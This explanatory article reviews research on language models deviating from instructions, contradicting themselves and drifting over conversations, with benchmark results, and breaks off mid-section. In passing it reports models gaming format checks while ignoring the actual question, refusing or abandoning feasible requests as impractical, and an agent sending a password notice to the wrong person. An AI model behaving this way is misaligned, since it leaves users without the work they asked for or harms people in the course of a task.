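# How often language models deviate from their instructions and contradict themselves, and what this means for engineering work

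## What counts as deviating from the input, and what as self-contradiction?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes deviate from their input, meaning that their output conflicts with the user's instructions or with material the user supplied. They also sometimes contradict themselves, meaning that the same model makes two statements about the same thing that cannot both be true. Both errors differ from getting a fact about the world wrong, although researchers often call all three "hallucination". The difference matters to engineers, who now use models to draft requirements, design documents and code, mainly because each error takes a different kind of check to find.

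### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the step. The text the model can read at that moment is its context. It holds the user's messages, any documents the user attached, and the model's earlier replies. It usually also holds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the application's developer puts before the conversation.

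A model receives a user's specification and the second page of its own output in the same way, as earlier text. Training makes new text likely to agree with both, but no separate step checks a finished sentence against either. A model can write out such a check, and recent models often do so before they answer, but they generate the check through the same token-by-token process.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance is involved in picking a token. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for running Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives it a range from 0 to 1, with a default of 1. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens turn up more often and the risk of error grows. At 0, the software takes the most likely token nearly every time.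 Researchers often choose 0 because it makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the most likely token correct. Users of newer models may not be able to set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A model judge is a language model that scores a model's output. Researchers use judges where no simple program could tell a good answer from a bad one, but a judge can make any of the errors it is checking for.

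### A brief for a cooling pump

Suppose an engineer asks a model to design a cooling pump for an industrial laser. The brief sets hard constraints, which are mandatory requirements that a checker can mark as met or not met. The pump must weigh at most 12 kg, move at least 40 litres a minute, and cost at most $900 to make. The brief doesn't specify a supply voltage.

If the model's draft gives a mass of 13 kg, it deviates from the input, even if every page agrees on that figure. A draft can also contradict itself without deviating from the input, for example if mass, flow and cost are all within limits but it gives a 24 V supply on page 2 and a 48 V supply on page 9. Neither voltage breaks an instruction, because choosing one was part of the job, but an electrician who reads only page 9 may order the wrong power supply.

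A draft can also follow the brief and be consistent but still be wrong. Suppose a draft gives the pump's mass as 11.5 kg throughout, which is within the 12 kg limit. This includes 3.4 kg for an aluminium housing containing 2,000 cm³ of metal, calculated with a density of 1.7 g/cm³. The real density of aluminium is about 2.7 g/cm³, so the housing will weigh 5.4 kg and the pump 13.5 kg, which is over the limit. The brief does not give the density of aluminium, and nothing else in the draft conflicts with the wrong value.

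A draft can deviate from its brief and contradict itself at the same time. If the brief allows 11 kg but not 13 kg, a draft with 11 kg on page 2 and 13 kg on page 9 makes both errors.

### What researchers call these errors

The pump's errors match the three categories in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey that a journal published in revised form in 2025. Input-conflicting output deviates from what the user provided. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a passage about "my friend Hill", and the summary calls the friend Lucas. Context-conflicting output conflicts with what the model itself wrote earlier. For example, an answer about the NBA commissioner begins with Adam Silver, then discusses his predecessor, Stern, as if they were the same man. Fact-conflicting output contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified, as when a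 model names the wrong queen as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal.

Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which a reader can judge from the conversation alone. Under faithfulness, they give separate names to two errors that Zhang and colleagues describe separately but give the same label. In the first, the output conflicts with the instruction, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that the capital is Paris, which is true but useless to the user. In the second, the output conflicts with supplied material, as when a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges". Huang and colleagues call a conflict within the output logical inconsistency. In their example,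 the model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

The two surveys use the word "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use "context conflict" for a conflict with the model's own earlier text, while Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for a conflict with material the user supplied. The pump draft with two voltages is therefore context-conflicting in Zhang's terms and logically inconsistent in Huang's. A draft that misquotes an attached data sheet is input-conflicting in Zhang's terms and context-inconsistent in Huang's. Both usages are narrower than the technical sense of context, which includes both the data sheet and the model's earlier pages. A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), avoids the problem by writing "preceding generated text" for the model's own words. It also adds a case the older surveys leave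 out, conflict with the worked examples that users put in a prompt to show what they want.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use 11 much narrower categories, because they wanted to train a model that names an error, marks the incorrect words and corrects them. Their categories correspond roughly to those of the two surveys as follows.

| The output conflicts with | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
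| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the user's instruction | input-conflicting | instruction inconsistency | wrong type of task; missed task requirement |
| material the user supplied | input-conflicting | context inconsistency | contradiction with the input; baseless information; omission |
| the model's own output | context-conflicting | logical inconsistency | contradiction within the output |
| the world | fact-conflicting | factual contradiction; factual fabrication | wrong single fact; wrong combination of facts; invented entity; invented claim about a real entity |

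The eleventh category is structural incoherence, text that repeats itself or breaks off, which need not contradict anything. Omission and baseless information are more useful categories for engineering, because "conflict" describes neither well. A pump draft with no cost estimate fails the brief even if no sentence in it contradicts the brief. Baseless information is an addition that the supplied material does not support, and Xu and colleagues count it as an error only where the task allows no additions. A design task allows many additions, such as the 24 V supply, which the engineer wanted. But the engineer did not want a line stating that the customer has already approved stainless steel fittings, when no one supplied that information.

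The schemes disagree on borderline cases because every label depends on what the output is compared with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should first state what counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Suppose a passage in the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this as an error, while one who studies general knowledge might not.

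Suppose the pump brief states that the coolant freezes at −50 °C, but the manufacturer's figure is −37 °C. A draft that uses −50 °C follows the input but is factually wrong, while one that silently corrects the figure to −37 °C deviates from the input. The engineer presumably wants a draft that points out the discrepancy, but a score that measures only whether the draft follows the input may give no credit for that.

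Even once the reference is fixed, definitions differ in two ways. Liu and colleagues treat ignoring an instruction as a separate kind of error, because they argue that a model can represent the situation correctly and still not do the task, whereas Huang and colleagues list it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues also class a claim that nobody can verify as "unknown", while Zhang and colleagues class it as fact-conflicting. Definitions still vary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the definition Kim, Gal and colleagues favour. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the output with.

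An agent's actions can also conflict with what it observes while working. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's unfaithful actions by whether they conflict with the task instructions, the agent's history of actions and results, or what the agent can currently observe. In one case, an agent had to send password notices to two colleagues. A click failed, so the chat window still showed Mike Chen, and the agent sent him the message meant for Mark Johnson. This action conflicted with the screen, which was neither the user's instruction nor anything the agent had written. In software work, project files that the user supplies are part of the input, so misreporting them is deviation from the input. A test result that appears partway through the job is harder to classify, but it is in the context, so a checker can compare the agent's report with it.

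Drift is deviation from the input that appears or grows over the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent's task. A turn is one user message and its reply. When a user adds constraints turn by turn, the model has more and more of them to satisfy. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) uses a constraint solver to distinguish answers that break constraints that could all be met together from cases where the constraints have become impossible to satisfy.

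### What each check needs

To find a deviation, a checker needs both the output and the brief. A few lines of code can check a hard constraint, for example by comparing the stated mass with 12. Softer instructions, such as "easy to service", need a person or a model judge. Going through the draft sentence by sentence won't reveal the missing cost estimate, so the checker also has to go through the brief and look for where the draft meets each requirement.

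Self-contradiction can be identified from the output alone. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) defines it as two logically inconsistent sentences from the same model on the same subject. The paper points out that at least one of the sentences must be false, and that logic alone can detect the contradiction, without outside knowledge. "False" is a little strong for a pump that does not exist yet, because no fact about the world settles whether its supply is 24 V or 48 V. The two figures still contradict each other, since one design cannot have both, but the checker cannot tell which to keep, so somebody has to decide.

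Checking for self-contradiction requires only the output, but it can still take a lot of work. A design document with 200 separate statements contains 19,900 pairs, and comparing pairs is not always enough. If the document lists a 7 kg pump body, a 6 kg motor and a total of 12 kg, any two of those figures are compatible, but all three together are not. To find the contradiction, the checker has to add the masses of the parts and compare the sum, 13 kg, with the stated total.

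Detecting a factual error requires something outside the conversation, such as a materials table, a supplier's catalogue or a test bench. In their paper on *Drowzee*, a method for testing models for factual errors, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise say that consistency checks can find conflicts with the input and with earlier output, while finding factual conflicts requires external sources.

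The detector that Xu and colleagues trained gives a rough idea of how far this holds in practice. They tested it on 2,248 short outputs, half of which contained an error that GPT-4o had inserted and annotators had checked or edited. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 71 on contradictions with the input and 74 on contradictions within the output, but only 36 on wrong single facts and 27 on wrong combinations of facts. When they gave the detector a relevant passage from Wikipedia, its score rose from 27 to 52 on combinations and from 81 to 98 on invented entities, but only from 36 to 38 on single facts.

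One of their results does not fit the pattern. On missed task requirements, such as a wrong length or format, the detector scored only 47 and caught 44% of the errors, although the requirement was in the text it was reading. Evidently a model may not use the evidence it has, which is a good reason to have a program check the 12 kg limit. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

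Consistency is much easier to check than truth, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, describe "stubborn" errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer with high confidence however often the software samples it. Kim and colleagues put each question to models in 30 rewordings, with varied instructions and sampling settings, and some questions drew a wrong answer every time with no expression of doubt. A model that learned the wrong density for aluminium, such as 1.7 g/cm³, could repeat it on every page and in every rerun. Checking a table of material properties or weighing the housing would reveal the error.

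## How many instructions does a model miss in a single request?

A current model given one or two familiar formatting rules rarely misses one. It misses more when the rules are unusual, when there are many of them, or when a rule depends on keeping count throughout the answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at a time. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint in fewer than half of the requests with seven constraints.

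### Scoring with programs

The easiest instructions to score are those that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for such instructions. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more instructions from 25 types, including word counts, required and forbidden words, numbers of paragraphs, and output in JSON (a standard data format).

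Even these simple checks can go wrong. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore published a strict score, which checks the output as it stands, and a loose score, which also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes the bold marks, the first line or the last line. The loose score keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that is slightly too long.

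Under strict scoring in November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts.

The second figure is lower because one miss fails the whole request. Suppose an engineer sends a model ten pump briefs, each with limits on mass, flow and cost, and the model meets 26 of the 30 limits, or 87%. Six of the ten drafts meet their brief in full if the four misses fall in different briefs, and eight do if the misses fall in just two. The engineer usually needs to know the share of drafts that meet every limit, since a light, cheap pump that moves too little water is no use.

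### Constraints that models had not practised

IFEval no longer separates the leading models, whose scores *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as near perfect. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 80% or more. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of instruction rather than at following instructions in general. At least one developer had described using those types to generate training data.

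The IFBench benchmark has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or using every standard punctuation mark at least once. It adds these to 300 requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench.

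Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting: models learned the test's particular rules too closely. This is probably only part of the explanation, because they also chose hard constraints. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than adding a title, whether or not a model has practised it. Better evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment in which they trained a model on familiar types of rule but with different numbers, for example sentence limits between 20 and 40 when the test used limits between 1 and 20. The model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range, so some of what it had learned applied only to the numbers it had practised.

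Training a model to pass such checks can also make its answers worse. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and wants the answer to include the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model kept repeating those words in bold and never addressed the question about the flower shop. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second reward for the general quality of the answer, but this slightly lowered the model's scores for following instructions.

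IFBench scores have risen a lot since then. By about mid-2026, the highest was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, lists 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models, including Opus 4.7. Ai2 notes that the models rank differently on general ability. This may be because some developers train for instruction following more than others do. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on constraints checked by programs and judges, and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench. An engineer choosing a model for strict formatting should therefore check IFBench scores separately from general ability.

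### From ten instructions to several thousand

IFEval and IFBench prompts contain at most a few constraints. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists. It asked 20 models for a business report that included certain exact words, such as "accountability", and counted each word as one instruction. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10, and each model wrote five reports for each list length. A program searched the reports for the words. The table gives the percentage of required words that each of six models included.

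| Model (2025 test) | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

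Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed threshold decay, staying near 100% up to at least 150 words and then falling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 showed linear decay, losing accuracy steadily as the list grew. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout showed exponential decay, losing most of their accuracy early and then levelling off. "Linear" describes GPT-4.1 only loosely, since it lost less than 3 percentage points between 10 and 100 words and then 21 between 100 and 250.

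Even the scores near 100% include some incomplete reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.6% at 50 words, which means one of its five reports was missing one word. At 100 words, its five reports were missing eight words in total.

When models made errors on long lists, they mostly left words out, and less often wrote a variant of the required word, such as "accountable". They missed words near the end of the list more often than words near the beginning. This effect was strongest for lists of around 150 to 200 words and much weaker above 300, where models dropped words from all parts of the list. Putting the most important requirements first may therefore help with a list of moderate length.

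These figures are out of date for the best models. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Its results for three of the older models were similar to the originals, but newer models included all 500 words, so it built a list of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words when asked to include about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

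Some newer models also failed to finish some reports. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Arize concludes that developers can now give models much longer instruction files, but acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

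The number of words a model can include on request may be a poor proxy for the number of instructions it can follow. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of words, yet in Vasileva's test it failed more than half of the requests with seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models tested failed more than half with three constraints or fewer. The test used 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs, and making each sentence longer than the last. On requests with eight constraints, the models met an average of 41% of the constraints, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

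The type of constraint made a large difference. Success at including a list of required words fell from 98% when that was the only constraint to 80% across all the tests, while success at writing an exact number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. A model can add a missing word almost anywhere, but the paragraph count depends on everything it writes.

Older results show a similar pattern. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested up to ten instructions at once for text and up to six for code. They also measured how often GPT-4o followed each instruction on its own. It always added a title and avoided commas when told to, but it got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time and a specific character count 62% of the time. In code, it always included a licence notice but followed the rule on variable name length only 79% of the time.

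Some failures in Vasileva's test came more from its settings than from the constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because it had been using up the lower limit on reasoning. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on solvable requests were refusals, which are easier to notice than an extra paragraph in a draft.

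### When the wording changes the result

An engineer could write "the pump must weigh at most 12 kg" or "keep the pump's mass to 12 kg or less". The requirement is the same, but the model receives different tokens, so the result can differ. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing of IFEval's prompts because a model might otherwise score well just by handling one phrasing well. A later benchmark, IFEval++, alters the prompts further, and Xu, Chen and colleagues note that this lowers some models' scores more than others'.

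In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) measured a related effect by changing a prompt's structure instead of its wording. Models had to answer reworded questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, either in sequence or by jumping between them. Across 10,000 evaluations of six open models, jumping reduced accuracy by up to 72%. Between 33% and 60% of the failures came from breaking the required order, not from lack of knowledge. Following the jumps is extra work, so changing only the wording would probably have a smaller effect.

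The order of the constraints seems to matter little in a short list. Vasileva shuffled the order in requests with up to 12 constraints and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether the model met it. Less is known about layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) points out that neither Jaroslawicz and colleagues nor Harada and colleagues varied the format of their prompts. Their figures may not apply to a brief with a different layout, such as a table.

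### Are format rules a fair test for engineering?

A pump brief is unlikely to ban commas, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived" because they used only rules that a program could check. These rules also have little to do with the main task, which is why a model could follow them and still ignore the flower shop's question.

Format tests could make models look worse than they would on real requirements, because some tests involve counting characters, which is awkward for a program that writes in tokens and which few engineering requirements depend on. They could also make models look better, because including a required word is easier than keeping a pump under 12 kg, for which a model has to choose parts and add up their masses.

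*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary technical writing. Models drafted documents on a given topic, with constraints on content as well as format. In most tasks, the prompt included an outline and each constraint applied to one section. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. The other tasks had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole document. The same three models scored 0.71, 0.66 and 0.65 on these, although they had far fewer constraints. Kimi K3, an open model, scored highest on the tasks without an outline, with 0.84.

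In a pump brief, "list a supplier for each part in the cost section" applies to one section, while "use metric units throughout" applies to the whole document. These results suggest that whole-document requirements need more checking. The scores give credit for partial success, so a draft that scores 0.96 on 50 constraints could still have about two misses. Small differences between models mean little, because a model judge scored many of the constraints and agreed only moderately well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.73). In tests by Xu, Chen and colleagues, changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

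Instructions written for agents are longer still. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of such instructions, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The models tested rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions. More recent models still often fail at this kind of work. In HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, an agent must follow a company's policies while doing office tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6%. These tasks also require software tools, so some failures may be tool mistakes rather than missed instructions.

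## Does a model keep to its instructions over a conversation?

Models follow instructions less reliably over a conversation than in a single message. If an engineer reveals the requirements a few at a time, the model often commits to a design before it has all of them, and later messages don't fully correct the design. If the engineer gives the whole brief first and then keeps asking for improvements, the design may stop meeting the brief, even though the model can still repeat every limit in it.

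### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) used tasks that models could already do. They split each task's instructions into pieces, which they call shards, and compared a model's results when it received the pieces together with its results when it received them separately.

One task was a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Melting removes 8 an hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Models received the problem in three forms:

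- In the full condition, one message contained the original problem.
- In the concatenated condition, one message listed the shards as bullet points.
- In the sharded condition, the first message asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight. Later messages added one shard each: he is preparing for a fight with his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

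In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more facts would follow. If the melting rate came last, a model might already have answered "three hours" (60 divided by 20) and would have to discard that answer.

The concatenated condition shows whether splitting and rewording the problem made it harder. If a model does well with the bullet points but badly in the sharded conversation, the cause must be how the information arrived.

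Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each condition. They report that average performance across more than 200,000 conversations fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% in sharded conversations. With the bullet points, models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction score, so rewording explains little of the loss. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

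| Task (GPT-4.1, 2025) | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for data tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The paper's figures for the average loss don't agree. The text gives 39%, a figure caption gives 35% without explanation, and a fall from 90% to 65% would be a loss of 28%. The full results support 39%, which is the average of the percentage losses on each task. In this average, GPT-4.1's fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts about as much as its fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

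In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, each sent in its own message, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, and further splitting made little difference.

Translation was an exception. When the same two models received a German document two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, because new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones. A pump brief is more like the snowball problem, since a mass limit added late may change the motor, the housing and the cost.

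### Why a second attempt may succeed

Models write with an element of chance, so ten runs of the same task can produce ten different scores. Laban and Hayashi summarise the scores S₁ to S_N for each instruction in three numbers, and then average each number over all instructions:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

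Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best runs and its worst.

The paper illustrates the difference with ten pass-or-fail tasks. With full instructions, a model passes nine tasks in every run and always fails the tenth, so its average and aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is 0. In sharded conversations, its average falls to 60. If this is because it can no longer do three of the nine tasks but still passes the other six every time, its aptitude falls to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it can still do all nine but passes each in only six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability rises to 90, and a user can't rely on it in any one conversation.

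The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points.

Unreliability (U) is a coarse measure for pass-or-fail tasks. With ten runs, two passes and eight passes both give a U of 100, so U is likely to rise whenever a success rate falls from near 100% towards the middle of the range. But aptitude would have fallen much further if the models had become unable to do the tasks.

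An engineer whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one than to continue. Lowering the temperature helps less. Setting it to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but in sharded conversations it stayed around 30. GPT-4o-mini showed no consistent improvement in sharded conversations. Laban and Hayashi suggest that one different token in an early reply can change everything that follows.

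### What goes wrong in these conversations

Laban and Hayashi identify four likely causes, the clearest of which is that models answer too early. On code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess at missing details, for example by assuming that no snowballs melt, and later messages may contradict those guesses.

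Models also tended to add to their earlier answers when they should have replaced them, so final answers in sharded conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained leftover code.

The third cause is that models use some parts of the conversation more than others. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. By the eighth message, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third. Models may therefore be most likely to miss a requirement given in the middle of a conversation.

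The fourth possible cause is long replies. For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared the runs with the shortest replies to the runs with the longest. On five of the six tasks, the runs with short replies scored 10% to 50% higher. Harder problems can't explain the difference, because each comparison was between runs of the same instruction. Still, none of the four analyses proves a cause, because the researchers observed when models answered and how much they wrote, but did not control either.

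### Restating the requirements

An obvious remedy is to repeat the requirements. Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of doing this on code, database, tool-call and maths tasks. In the "recap" condition, the user restated all the requirements in one extra message at the end. In the "snowball" condition, each new message repeated all the earlier requirements.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | With snowball | With recap |
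| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

A final recap of the instructions recovered about half of the loss. Repeating them in every message recovered less, 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini, although the paper gives a range of 15% to 20%. Laban and Hayashi call the recap unrealistic because software can't tell which message will be the last. An engineer usually knows when a brief is complete, so this objection matters less in design work.

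GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the recap came after a long exchange, but 90.9 when the same information came as bullet points in a fresh conversation (the concatenated condition). The earlier exchange evidently still lowered the score. This fits the paper's advice to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said and then paste the result into a new conversation. The engineer should check the result before pasting it, since the model may leave something out.

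Laban and Hayashi think real users would see larger losses, because their simulated user always supplied all the information and never changed the subject. But real users can object to a wrong assumption as soon as they see it, which the simulated user wasn't designed to do.

### Newer models, and models trained for this

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) later applied the same method to 750 questions that require several facts and found a smaller loss. It tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B, with search systems that fetched relevant documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Without a search system, answer quality fell by 17%. Unreliability rose by 47%.

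The ten models included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and finding a fact is a different task from writing a program, so these figures don't show that newer models have largely solved the problem. Handa and Azad also found that repeating earlier messages nearly removed the loss for some search systems, a better result than Laban and Hayashi got with models alone.

Training can remove much of the loss, at least for small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used examples in which the right response to an incomplete problem was to wait or ask for the missing fact. The second stage used two copies of each model. One copy received the whole problem in one message, and the other received it in pieces. Training then moved the second copy's probabilities for the tokens of the final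 answer closer to the first copy's.

Chen and colleagues measure the share of the gap that training closed as

R = (sharded score after training − sharded score before) / (concatenated score before − sharded score before).

| Model, on maths problems | Concatenated, before | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
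| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6 after the first stage, which taught it to wait, and 71.7 after both stages. With a little extra training, the improvement carried over to other tasks. For example, Phi-4's score on sharded database queries rose from 38.5 to 82.2. Because the only teacher for the final answers was the model itself, the results suggest that these models could already do the tasks and that their main problem was answering too soon.

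The evidence is limited to small models, about 100 test problems per task and a cooperative simulated user. The smallest model's score on the concatenated problems also fell from 60.2 to 52.6. Users of a commercial model can't retrain it this way. The four methods Chen and colleagues tried that don't require training, such as telling the model to wait until it had all the information, helped little or made results worse.

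### A fixed brief and repeated requests for improvement

Giving the whole brief at the start avoids the problem of early guesses, but the design can still move away from the brief as the user asks for changes. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with a benchmark called DriftBench. (Kawada's similarly named DRIFT-BENCH is a different benchmark.) It contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and a list of banned moves. Seven models wrote research proposals to meet these briefs, in 2,116 runs under four conditions:

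- a single message asking for a proposal
- six turns in which the user said only "Continue." before asking for the final proposal
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component"
- the same pressure, with two extra turns, called checkpoints, that brought the model back to the brief

After each of the first five turns in the longer conversations, Kruthof also asked the model to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves. Each request went into a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer couldn't act as a reminder. Every restatement that the output limit didn't cut short was at least 80% accurate, yet many of the proposals no longer met the constraints.

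Kruthof calls the share of such cases the knows-but-violates rate. A run under pressure counts if the model's last restatement of the constraints is at least 80% accurate and a model judge scores its final proposal below the maximum of 4 for keeping to them, meaning at least one constraint was stretched or broken. "Knows" means only that the model can restate the constraints on request. The brief was still in the context, so the restatement didn't test memory.

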